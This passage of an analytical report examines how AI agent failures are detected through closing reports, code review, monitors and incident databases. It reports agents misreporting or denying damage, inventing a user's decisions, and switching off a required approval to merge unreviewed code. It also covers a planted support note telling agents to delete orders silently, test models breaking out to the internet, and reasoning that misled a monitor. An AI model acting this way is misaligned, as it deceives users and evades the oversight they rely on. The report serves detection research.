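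Agents also run when nobody is there to watch. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro, told Vorwerck that he started an agent at 10 p.m. and it worked until 5 a.m. It produced three pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Zhou usually has three or four sessions running at once and checks in when he needs to. If an agent makes a mistake while he is asleep and the automated check misses it, his first chance to notice is when he reads the finished work or the agent's closing report.

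## What users learn after an agent has finished

After an unattended run, the user usually starts with the agent's own closing report, so the main evidence about the work comes from the system that needs checking. Such a report can mislead without any intent to deceive. In the overnight clean-up, for example, an agent that mistook two customers for one would count the lost record among the 1,900 duplicates it removed.

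Besides reading the agent's report, users can open the changed files, rerun the tests or compare the database with the previous day's backup. An unexpected bill may show that an agent left rented servers running, and customers or strangers may complain. But checking takes effort, and bills and complaints can take weeks to arrive, whereas the report is on the screen as soon as the user returns. Test results can also be wrong. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes agent-driven development at Bashi AI, a fintech startup, where a script for merging code recorded failed checks as passed.

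### Damaged databases and missing reports

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) compared what agents reported with what they had done. In the main trials, agents running on four small AI models worked on an invented shop's data in nine database systems. Many of the tasks, such as freeing disk space or clearing out test data, could easily go wrong. The agent had 15 turns to do the work and file a report. A program then measured the damage by comparing the data before and after, without relying on the agent's report.

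The agents caused damage in 739 of these trials, and 172 of those (23%) ended without a usable account of it. In 123 cases the agent filed no report. In the other 49, the agent missed or denied the damaging change in its report. Those 49 make up 8% of the 616 reports filed.

Agents more often left no report than denied a change, mainly because of the turn limit. In 122 of the 123 trials without a report, the agent used up its 15 turns before writing one, and in the other the model failed with an error. A higher limit would probably have produced more reports, some of them misleading. Denials were rarer but may harm detection more, because they give the user a reason to stop looking, while a missing report at least shows that the run did not end normally.

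The program that scored the reports mainly checked whether a report named the thing that had changed. When the researchers reread the 49 reports it had flagged, 23 turned out to be accurate. One had named the deleted table and added that another table was untouched, which the program scored as a denial. Counting those 23 as accurate leaves 149 of 739 damaging trials (20.2%) without a usable account, and 26 of 616 reports (4.2%) that missed or denied the change. Both figures are lower bounds, because nobody reread the other 567 reports, and a report can name the right table but misdescribe what happened to it.

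Kaya and colleagues also left out a planned human audit of the scoring because they had not documented it well enough. They did not test any leading commercial models, which may report more reliably. The experiment shows that an agent's report can fail in both ways, but its percentages are a poor guide to current products.

Outsiders can also try to stop an agent from reporting damage. One customer support note in the shop's data contained instructions for AI assistants to delete every cancelled order and not mention it. On four of the database systems, agents that read the note carried out the deletion in 35% to 48% of trials. The researchers advise users to work out what to restore by comparing the state of the database before and after the run, not by trusting the agent's report.

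### False claims of success in coding sessions

The AI research organisation Transluce examined about 8,600 coding sessions to find out how often agents mislead users in real work. Its August 2026 paper, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, covers two behaviours. An agent oversells when its messages would give a reasonable user a better impression of the work than its own test results and logs support. It weakens review when it skips or disables a check on its work without the user's permission.

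Some of the sessions came from Transluce's staff, and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of real sessions by open-source developers. Its 6,000 sessions contain more than 63,000 user messages, about ten per session, so many of these users were present for at least part of the work. The results therefore describe coding agents in ordinary use, and unattended runs may differ.

An AI model, Claude Opus 5, judged each transcript against written instructions. Another model, Claude Fable, had drafted the instructions from Transluce's descriptions and examples, and staff rewrote them where necessary. Transluce tested the instructions on 100 random sessions, checked cases the judge marked as severe, and compared the judge's verdicts with a small set that people had labelled. A third model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then made the best case that each severe verdict was wrong and decided whether to overturn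 it. Staff reviewed the disagreements and revised the instructions again.

A case counted as severe if the behaviour was blatant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into a live product.

| Sessions with a severe case | Public sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
| Weakening review | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

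The rates at which agents weakened review depend heavily on whose sessions are sampled. One user supplied almost half of the roughly 95 severe cases. That user had given the agents detailed rules for code review, so there were more rules to break. Many other sessions required no review, so the agent had nothing to skip. Differences in rules, tasks and models may also explain why Transluce found almost no severe cases among its own staff.

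The checks on the judge mostly looked for false alarms, so they provide less information about how many severe cases it missed. The judge was also instructed to treat unclear cases as not severe. The true rates in these sessions could therefore be higher than those in the table.

In one severe case, an agent was supposed to ask a user sixteen questions about a planned product. The tool for asking them was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up the user's decisions, saved them in a file for other agents to follow, and presented a summary titled "Decisions Captured". The user noticed because the summary listed choices they had never made.

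Another agent left much less for its user to notice. The project's settings required someone to approve each change before it entered the main code. The agent turned that requirement off, merged its own change and turned the requirement back on. It told the user only that the automated tests had passed and that it was merging. Because the settings were back in order afterwards, the user could have discovered the missing approval only from the history of the change or the transcript.

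Omissions were the hardest to detect. If an agent writes that all tests passed, the judge can look for a test run and read its result. But if an agent declares a change ready without starting a review its instructions require, the judge has to know about the requirement and search the entire transcript to confirm there was no review. Transluce chose not to measure some related behaviours, such as laziness, because proving that an agent had neglected something was so hard. A user who has only the agent's report is worse off than the judge, since an omission leaves no statement to check.

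### Loud, quiet and external failures

Whether a user eventually learns of a failure depends largely on the effects it leaves behind. A loud failure stops something that people rely on. The deletion of PocketOS's database was one, and Kaya and colleagues recount two others. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a production database belonging to the founder of SaaStr, and in February 2026 a coding agent deleted DataTalks.Club's production database. Users usually discover failures like these quickly, whatever the agent reports. Replit's agent falsely told the founder that the data could not be restored, which could have delayed the repair but not hidden the loss. Replit's restore function then recovered the data.

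After a quiet failure, everything still appears to work, as with the shop's wrongly merged customers. The database experiment produced other examples. One task asked the agent to fix a nightly revenue report that kept failing on the order data. In 19 of 612 trials, agents deleted live orders in a way that the study's main damage measures did not detect, and the researchers found these deletions only by reading transcripts. A shop owner in that position might see the report running again and have no reason to look further.

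In another trial, an agent asked to free disk space cut the retention period for audit records from seven days to four, which nobody would notice until they needed a record older than four days.

Users never learn about some quiet failures. For example, an agent may claim to have tested a feature when it did not. If the feature is broken, someone may find out when they first use it. But if it happens to work, only the transcript will show that the agent never tested it, and the user may trust the agent's next claim a little more.

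External failures harm someone who does not know that an agent was involved, as happened at DseWiki. The person who started the agent can have a transcript of the run but no sign that anyone was harmed. The failure may surface only when somebody connects the harm to the run, which may never happen if the people harmed blame an ordinary hacker or a careless stranger.

Users who discover a failure late can also lose the chance to repair it or find its cause. ClickHouse, one of the database systems in the experiment, keeps a deleted table for 480 seconds by default, after which the command for restoring it no longer works. According to Manji, Claude Code deletes its transcripts after about 30 days. Someone who discovers a wrong record two months after a run may therefore have no log with which to trace the error.

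### Whether people check the finished work

It might not matter much that nobody watches an agent, or that its report is unreliable, if somebody examines the finished work before it is used. Software developers can check an agent's changes in a pull request, where automated tests run and a colleague can read the code before approving it. Several studies from 2026 measured how often people review code written by agents.

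Human review of agents' code has become much more common in public projects. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues sampled projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). In mid-2025, more than half of the agent pull requests that entered these projects had received no human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the 14% for pull requests by people.

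The reviewer was often the person who had started the agent. Averaged across projects and over the whole period, that person was the only reviewer of 40.1% of agent pull requests. Someone else took part in reviewing about 25% of agent pull requests, compared with 48% of human ones. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared agent and human pull requests reviewed by the same maintainers and found that a third party approved 35% of the agent pull requests and 53% of the human ones. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of accepted pull requests made by a person working with AI received no outside review or comment.

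The person who started the agent can still detect a failure by reviewing its work, and they know best what it was meant to do. But they may already have accepted the agent's report, and they are likely to still have any misunderstanding that was in the original request. A second reviewer offers some protection against both problems.

Other data show far less review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61.4% of 33,596 agent pull requests. AI systems alone reviewed another 22.7%, leaving about 16% with a recorded human review. The low rate may be due more to the projects than to the agents. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, similar shares of each had a human review (30% and 31%). People may also inspect code without leaving a record.

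The number of comments on a pull request does not show how carefully people read it. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments on average than those by people. In the sample by Agarwal and colleagues, half of agent pull requests received no comments, compared with 38% of human ones. A few long discussions can raise an average even if most pull requests get little attention. Many comments also contain no human judgement of the code. Duma and colleagues found that AI systems wrote 72% of the review comments on agent pull requests, and that 28% of the human comments were instructions to an AI tool.

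*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at one software company as AI came to write about 90% of its pull requests. Over that period, human review became rarer and less thorough.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Review with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Any AI review | 19% | 84% |

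About half of pull requests got human approval without a comment throughout. An approval without a comment may follow a careful reading or none.

The best evidence that the decline did little harm comes from the same company. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. This is some evidence against a surge of obvious faults. However, developers undo a change only after noticing that something is wrong, so a steady rate could mean that the code stayed equally good or that it got worse and people noticed a smaller share of the faults.

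A recorded approval does not prove that a person looked, either. Manji, the technical lead at Bashi AI, ran many agents through a personal GitHub account. From October 3, 2026, the company required someone other than the author to approve every merge into the main code, and the records show such an approval for all 263 merges over the next two weeks. For 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. Some of these approvals passed on Manji's decision and others rested on the agent's judgement, but nobody had recorded which were which. This is one small company's experience, but the same could happen wherever agents act through people's accounts.

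Even when people do review changes, they miss many defects. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed 39% of defects. If people reviewed 68% of changes and caught defects at that rate, they would catch about 27% of all defects. This is only an illustration, because the two percentages come from different settings. Automated tests and AI reviewers would also catch some of the remaining defects.

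Tests give the most protection when the agent can't alter them. One agent in Transluce's study disabled an automatic error check by adding a line to the top of every file in two folders. Changes to tests may also get less scrutiny than changes to other code. Agarwal and colleagues found that, in projects that sometimes skip review, 69% of agent pull requests for tests were merged without human review, compared with 25% of those for bug fixes.

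Code review also covers only changes to files, not the emails an agent sent or the records it deleted while working. Much of the work people give to agents never goes through code review. The shop owner's customer database, for example, has no reviewer except the shop owner.

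## What automated monitors and later log searches find

Automated monitoring is the strongest reply to the claim that agent failures go unseen. The shop owner may never open the transcript of the overnight clean-up, but a monitor could read all two hundred actions in minutes and check the agent's closing report against them. A chat log usually ends with the chatbot's reply, so there is less to check. If the owner copies a faulty command from a chat and runs it by hand, the log does not show which customer records it deletes. Chats can also be very personal, which gives companies a reason to examine them less. If machines read every agent transcript but few chats, agent failures could become easier to detect than chat failures.

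Automated monitors also don't tire as people do. In Anthropic's trial with planted commands, the testers did worse late in a session, but the monitors did not. A company that learns of a new kind of failure can search for it in transcripts from months ago.

A log helps detect failures only if somebody runs a monitor over it and a person acts on the result. In 2026 several organisations published enough about their monitoring to show how often that happens.

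### Live blocking, later review and retrospective search

A live monitor checks an action before it takes effect and can stop it, as Claude Code's auto mode does. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another that the company built for its test environments. If a model tries to break out of the environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. But each false alarm interrupts the work. Anthropic doesn't use its standard live checks in cybersecurity tests, for example, because they would flag too much.

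Other monitors review transcripts after the run, or after each step, without stopping anything. They can't prevent the first failure, but they can spend more time on each transcript, and a false alarm wastes only a reviewer's time.

In a retrospective search, a company goes back through stored logs for a particular problem, often because of something that happened elsewhere. It can search stored chats in bulk this way, just as it can agent logs. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 contractors used Anthropic's models from May 2025 to April 2026 without the usual filters for biological weapons. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged, but Anthropic still had transcripts. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a later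 search with an AI model flagged 62 of them, apart from deliberate tests, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse. That search looked for dangerous requests by people, not for failures by the model.

### Anthropic's searches in July, August and September

The cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 all happened in tests where a model had to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. The models ran without the safeguards that come with released products, and each had been told incorrectly that it had no internet access.

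Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company started reviewing its tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and had found three incidents by the next day. They involved six of the 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In one incident, the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public collection of Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. PyPI's security system then removed the package.

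By July 30 Anthropic had contacted two of the three organisations whose systems the models had entered. Neither of these harmed organisations had noticed the incidents, which the log search had found. Without the transcripts, the incidents might have stayed unknown.

However, the earliest of the three dated from April, so the evidence had been available for months. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, uses this against the company's argument that its monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour, since Anthropic had the logs but noticed nothing until events at OpenAI prompted it to look. Anthropic's explanation is consistent with that criticism. The company writes that it had monitored some high-risk tests, a few of them live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts after the fact.

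The July search was also incomplete. In a follow-up letter, the office of US congressman Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether the three incidents were the only ones. The search had missed a fourth, the January incident that staff found in August. Anthropic had used an AI agent to look for runs with possible internet access, and the agent overlooked a set of them, so no monitor checked what they contained.

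Anthropic then ran a much wider search, which it reports covered about 481 million transcripts, including tests unrelated to cybersecurity, training runs and the logs of agents started by other agents. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then read those more closely. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or worse severity.

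This is good evidence that few other break-ins of this kind were hidden in those logs. It would be stronger if the search had also found incidents that its designers didn't know about, or failures planted to test it, because a search built after studying four incidents will probably find those four. The result doesn't rule out milder incidents, and it has little bearing on failures that need no internet access, such as an agent's false claim to have run a test.

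The four incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. Seven in 481 million runs is not a general failure rate for agents, because most of those runs gave a model no reason to attack anything and the search covered only one kind of failure.

### Network traffic at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, discovered its own incident from network traffic. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team noticed on July 28, 2026, that data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's transcript within minutes. They found that the agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press for its approval. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

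It then reviewed all 122 runs of the test with automated scans and expert readers, who found 19 actions outside the test's scope in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The activity had started on July 25, so the earliest actions went unnoticed for about three days.

This was another cybersecurity test with safeguards switched off, but this time AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. It had not built a monitor to watch the runs. The alert came from general security monitoring, and only the later search of the transcripts revealed the full extent of what the agents had done. An agent that did similar things over an ordinary connection might not have triggered an alert. A maintainer of the open-source project also spotted the malicious code and rejected it, which helped to prevent harm, but it was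 the network alert that led AISI to its own agents.

Out-of-scope actions occurred in 8% of AISI's runs, while Anthropic's July search found incidents in about 0.004%. The gap is weak evidence of how well either organisation detects failures, because AISI counted attempts as well as successful break-ins, and some of its runs had a faulty prompt that made the task appear unsolvable within the rules.

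### OpenAI's monitoring of everyday coding work

OpenAI monitors the coding agents its employees use at work. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), an AI model reads each session within 30 minutes after it ends, including the agent's reasoning, its actions and their results. The model looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's security rules, and sends suspicious cases to people. Less than 0.1% of the traffic goes unreviewed, mostly from custom or local setups.

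Over five months, the monitor read tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, and many of those came from staff testing the system. No real session triggered the highest alert level, which OpenAI reserves for serious cases such as coherent scheming.

Even if there were only ten million sessions, 1,000 alerts would be one per 10,000 sessions. Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8% of public coding sessions. OpenAI's agents may well behave better, but we can't tell from these two rates, because Transluce's judge checked for misleading statements and OpenAI's monitor checked mainly for agents that broke rules or acted against the user's intent. An overnight run that ends with an overconfident summary could pass OpenAI's review without an alert. Readers therefore need to know what a monitor checked for before they can draw conclusions about agents from a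 low alert rate.

The monitor flagged every case that employees reported separately, and others that would probably have gone unnoticed. But the cases employees notice may also be the easiest for a monitor to catch. OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure how many failures the monitor misses in real work.

### Miss rates and false alarms

Researchers can measure a monitor's errors by testing it on cases they already know to be failures or faultless. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of faultless cases it leaves unflagged. The miss rate is 100% minus the sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate is 100% minus the specificity, so a monitor with 90% sensitivity has a 10% miss rate.

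*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 AI models as monitors on 1,505 tasks, each with one response that contained misbehaviour and one that did not. The best monitor missed less than 10% of the misbehaviour and the worst missed about 70%. Monitors that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54), so part of the difference between them was how readily they raised an alarm.

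Detection also varied with the type of misbehaviour. The monitors were best at catching open violations, such as insecure code or help with a harmful request. They often missed cases where a hint in the prompt had pushed a model to a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues suggest that this influence can be spread through the whole response rather than confined to a single line. People reading chats have similar difficulty. Results for specification gaming, where a model exploits a loophole to appear successful without doing the task, fell in between and varied widely.

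When Yang and colleagues required monitors to quote evidence for each alarm, the monitors missed fewer open violations, but their false alarms rose sharply. The researchers suspect that this requirement leads monitors to read too much into harmless text.

Training a monitor to catch one kind of failure can make it worse at catching another. The researchers trained a small model to recognise insecure code, and its miss rate fell from 59% to zero, with 3% false alarms. But the model then missed 86% of the specification gaming in coding tasks, up from 49% before any training. When trained on the full set of examples, it still missed 70%. A company's monitor could therefore detect familiar failures almost perfectly but miss most new ones.

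Yang and colleagues mostly chose inexpensive models, so the best monitors now in use may do better. In results Anthropic published in April 2026, its internal monitor flagged every artificial transcript in a set showing dangerous or scheming behaviour, but only five of seven real ones that staff had selected because an agent had been reckless or created a security risk. Seven cases are too few for a reliable rate, but real failures may be harder to recognise than ones written for a test.

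The same monitor flagged about 1% of ordinary internal traffic. Serious failures are so rare that, even at this rate, false alarms can easily outnumber them. If a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate had been run on the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July search and had caught all six that involved break-ins, it would also have raised about 1,410 false alarms. Only one flag in 236 would have been correct.

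### How an agent's reasoning affects a monitor

Many monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. This often helps, because a model may state a plan before carrying it out, but the reasoning can also mislead the monitor if it is wrong.

Anthropic tested two of its monitors on transcripts of the three incidents from July. Neither had been in use during those runs.

| Model in the incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Result from the monitor that reviews transcripts later |
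|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Caught (flagged about 50% of actions during the attack) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Probably missed (flagged about 1% of actions) |
| Internal research model | 7% | Caught, but only because the model wrote that it had caused harm |

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, which led the later monitor to treat the model's actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

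Hiding the reasoning from monitors doesn't always work, though. The internal research model's monitor raised no alarm when it saw only the actions and results. Anthropic suggests that the harm may have been hard to detect from the transcript. The shop's database has the same problem. A monitor might notice that a script merges customers with the same name, but the transcript may not show that two of them are different people, and the owner, who would know, isn't reading it.

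### From a flag to a person

A flag leads to detection only if it reaches someone who takes it seriously. Anthropic's staff cannot read every transcript that its main monitor flags, so a second automated stage discards about 95% of the flags. Researchers then read roughly 50 transcripts a week. To test the second stage, the company added five transcripts from a security exercise to a day of real traffic, and the system passed four on to staff.

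The monitor did worse with two real accidents in which an agent running on Claude Mythos Preview deleted large numbers of jobs from a computing cluster. It flagged both, but the second stage dropped them, probably because Anthropic had designed it to detect catastrophic risks. Both deletions clearly went against what the user wanted, and Anthropic writes that it would have liked the monitor to surface them.

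People can also dismiss a correct warning. When Anthropic used monitors to find flaws in the environments where it trains its models, reviewers sometimes rejected real problems as false alarms, and the flawed environments stayed in use longer.

The chance that a company notices a failure is again found by multiplying the rates at several steps. Suppose monitoring covers 90% of failures, the monitor flags 90% of those, the second stage passes on 80% of the flagged failures, and reviewers recognise 90% of what reaches them. The company would then notice about 58% of failures. The example at the start of this report assumed that 40% of chat failures and 5% of agent failures were recorded, but with monitoring this good, a company's internal records could include a larger share of agent failures than of chat failures. If monitoring covered only 10% of failures, the company would notice about 6%.

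### Who has this kind of monitoring

Large AI developers publish the most about monitoring their own staff's agents, and even there the coverage is uneven. ai.rud.is lists the shares of internal traffic that Anthropic monitored, according to its August risk report:

| Internal traffic | Share monitored |
|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning from common agent software | 100% |
| Other outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
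| Consequential actions from common coding agents, with the preceding context | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use, with the preceding context | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A 25% sample of exchanges with the model can cover more than 25% of an agent's actions. An agent run consists of many exchanges, and each new one usually includes much of what came before, so a monitor that reads a later exchange can also see earlier actions. If a company samples 25% of exchanges independently, a run with 20 exchanges has a 99.7% chance of having at least one sampled. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the chance is about 4%, or 33% for a run with 200 exchanges. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its advanced agents.

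ai.rud.is describes an incident in which an Anthropic employee, whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored, gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents that ran without permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People learned of the deletion from the damage. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

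METR, an outside research group, studied internal models and monitoring at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

The released models that customers' agents run on often have live filters, but these mainly target misuse by people, and auto mode protects only those who use it. Anthropic mentions thumbs-down ratings, emails and social media posts as sources of information about unexpected behaviour outside the company. As with chat failures, somebody has to notice a problem first. Some customers also have agreements under which Anthropic keeps none of their data, so it can't search that data for a failure months later. ai.rud.is reports that the company is moving towards keeping data from its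 most capable models for 30 days, partly because some attacks become visible only across many requests.

A customer can keep its own transcripts and run its own monitor, but it must pay for the computing and for people to review what the monitor flags. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing for safety monitoring at 20% during OpenAI's development work. A bank might accept a similar cost for its agents, but a shop owner with one overnight task is unlikely to set up a monitor.

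When people run open models, whose files anyone can download, on their own computers, the developer receives no transcripts, so it cannot review the runs or search them later. Users have to arrange any monitoring or log searches themselves. They can use another open model as the monitor, but in the tests by Yang and colleagues, open models generally missed considerably more misbehaviour than commercial ones.

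## How unequal detection distorts user reports and incident databases

Companies publish only a small part of what their monitors find. People outside them mostly learn about AI failures from users' complaints, social media posts, incident databases and legally required reports. Each kind of record depends on a different person noticing the failure first.

| Record | What enters it | Who has to notice first |
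|---|---|---|
| Complaints inside sessions | Failures the user objects to in writing | The user, before the session ends |
| Public posts | Failures somebody describes online | A user or bystander willing to post |
| News-based databases | Failures journalists write about | Someone affected, then a journalist |
| Curated collections | Failures researchers select from tests and publications | A tester, a company or a security researcher |
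| Legal reports | Failures that meet a legal definition | The company that developed the model |

### Complaints inside coding sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,574 coding-agent sessions from 1,639 public projects. About 12,200 were in code editors such as Cursor, where developers tend to work closely with the agent. The other 8,300 or so were in command-line tools such as Claude Code, where developers more often hand over larger tasks.

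The researchers counted a failure only if the developer objected to something the agent did. An AI model searched the sessions for such objections, and a second pass discarded nearly half of its 29,896 findings because the conversation did not support them. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 and judged 93% of that sample to be genuine.

The agent broke an explicit instruction in 38% of these failures, misread what the developer wanted in 27%, and misreported its own work in 23%. Some failures fell into more than one category. About 90% of the failures only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust, and 11 failures did damage that was hard to reverse.

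Where the log showed that a problem was resolved, the agent had fixed it unprompted in 3% of cases and after an objection in 91%. The 3% is low partly because the study doesn't count a mistake as a failure if the agent repairs it before the developer objects.

Tang and colleagues found 0.132 failures per user message in editors and 0.051 in command-line tools, so agents appear to fail 2.6 times as often in editors. But the study's percentages for each kind of use imply about 0.85 failures per editor session and 0.68 per command-line session, so the editor rate is only about 25% higher. The gap is smaller per session because command-line sessions usually contain more messages.

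A command-line agent probably also does more work per message than an editor agent, so it would draw more complaints per message if it were equally reliable per action and developers noticed its failures equally often. It drew fewer, so command-line agents may be more reliable, their tasks may be easier, or developers may miss more of their failures. The study can't separate these explanations because the two groups used different agents for different work, and the command-line sessions were concentrated in later months, when agents may have improved.

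This method counts a session as a success if the user doesn't complain. A developer who writes one message and checks the result elsewhere has no chance to object in the log. In the 517 sessions with OpenAI's Codex, the median number of user messages was one, so at least half of the sessions had no second message that could contain a complaint, and they added nothing to the failure count whatever the agent did. The shop owner's overnight clean-up would also count as a success. An AI judge that reads the whole transcript, like Transluce's, can count failures the user never mentioned.

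Developers who work in editors also leave some failures unreported, because they can fix a small bug by hand without telling the agent. Tang and colleagues point out that people are more likely to complain when an agent breaks an instruction than when it makes a minor coding error. Faulty code made up 23% of failures in editors and 8% in command-line tools, while broken instructions made up 32% in editors and 49% in command-line tools. Some of this difference may come from what developers can see. They may learn from an agent's closing message that it published a change without permission, but they usually have to read or run the code to find a bug.

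Complaint rates also depend on what counts as a complaint. According to Tang and colleagues, *SWE-chat*, which supplied 5,785 of the sessions, found that users pushed back in 41% of turns. That is eight times the 0.051 failures per message they found in command-line sessions, most of which came from *SWE-chat*.

### Public posts on X

Shaffer Shane and colleagues, at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, collected 3,391,950 posts from X between October 12, 2025, and March 12, 2026. The posts mentioned AI together with words that suggested deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. The researchers were looking for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its user or developer doesn't want, and for related behaviour such as ignoring direct instructions.

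| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts an inexpensive AI model considered possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at least 5 out of 9 for evidence | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging posts about the same event | 698 |

A score of 5 required clear evidence, usually a screenshot, and a reason to think scheming or related behaviour explained the incident better than an ordinary error. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so small changes in the scoring could change the total considerably.

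A failure entered this collection only if a user noticed it, thought it was more than a mistake, took a screenshot and posted it publicly. If the behaviour was covert, the user also had to see through the concealment. In one case, a user asked an agent running on the model Kimi to start Claude Opus. The agent failed to do so, then pretended to be Opus for seven hours before telling the user the truth. The user might have had nothing to post if the agent had kept up the pretence.

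The collection probably over-represents agent failures relative to chat failures. Most of Shaffer Shane and colleagues' examples involve agents that edited files, ran commands or took over accounts. Many X users work in technology, and they are more likely than most people to use agents and to recognise when one has exceeded its permissions. But they may be unable to post about what happens at work because the transcripts are confidential. An agent that misbehaves in a bank's internal system is therefore much less likely to appear in the collection than one that misbehaves on a hobbyist's laptop.

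Sometimes someone other than the user notices the failure. The incident with the highest score, 8 out of 9, began when an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular Python library. After the maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice. Shambaugh then wrote about the episode. Because the agent had attacked him by name in public, someone was likely to notice the failure even if the agent's owner never looked at the run.

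### Splitting a rising count into its causes

The number of incidents in the collection rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, or 4.9-fold. The count is the product of use, the true rate *r* and the detection probability *d*, so their growth factors multiply too:

growth in records = growth in use × growth in *r* × growth in *d*

Shaffer Shane and colleagues had no figures for any of these factors, so they compared the rise with a 1.7-fold rise in posts that passed the first screening and a 1.3-fold rise in posts that expressed a negative reaction to AI. The share of screened posts with credible evidence of an incident rose from 0.2% to 0.6%, so more talk about AI doesn't seem to explain the whole increase.

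If the growth in screened posts measures how much more willing people became to report an incident, then *d* rose 1.7-fold, and changes in use and the true rate must together account for the remaining factor of 2.9. Several combinations of the two would produce that factor, including one in which the systems became more reliable. The fourth row of the table shows the result if *d* grew faster than the screened posts did.

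| Growth in use | Growth in true rate (*r*) | Growth in detection (*d*) | Growth in records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 4.9 |
| 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 4.9 |
| 4.0 | 0.72 | 1.7 | 4.9 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.45 | 4.9 |

The growth in screened posts is also an imperfect measure of *d*. If real incidents become more common, people will write more posts about them, so dividing by 1.7 removes part of the increase the researchers want to find. But users may also have learned to take better screenshots or recognise scheming more easily, in which case *d* would have risen by more than a factor of 1.7.

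A shift in use from chat to agents can also raise the average true rate of incidents, even if neither becomes less reliable. As an invented example, suppose that one in a million chats and 20 in a million agent runs contain an incident of this kind. If agent runs grow from 5% to 20% of all use, the average rises from 1.95 to 4.8 per million, about 2.5-fold. Such a shift is plausible for these five months, when the open-source agent software OpenClaw and several models built for agent work came out.

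Shaffer Shane and colleagues ran statistical tests that make chance a very unlikely explanation for the rise. They acknowledge that the tests can't show whether the rise came from a change in the systems or in how people use them or report on them. To estimate the growth in *r*, they would need the number of agent runs each month and some measure of how *d* had changed.

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insurance for AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to adjust incident counts for growth in use. They built an index of incidents from the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, and an index of use from figures such as the number of users and companies' spending on AI models. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

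Trout and colleagues read this as a sign that AI systems are becoming more reliable, though they call the conclusion directional rather than definitive. But dividing incidents by use gives *r* times *d*, so an 80% fall in detection with no change in reliability would give the same result. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting in the AI Incident Database is growing as individual failures become too routine to attract coverage, and that this heavily outweighs the effect of greater public attention.

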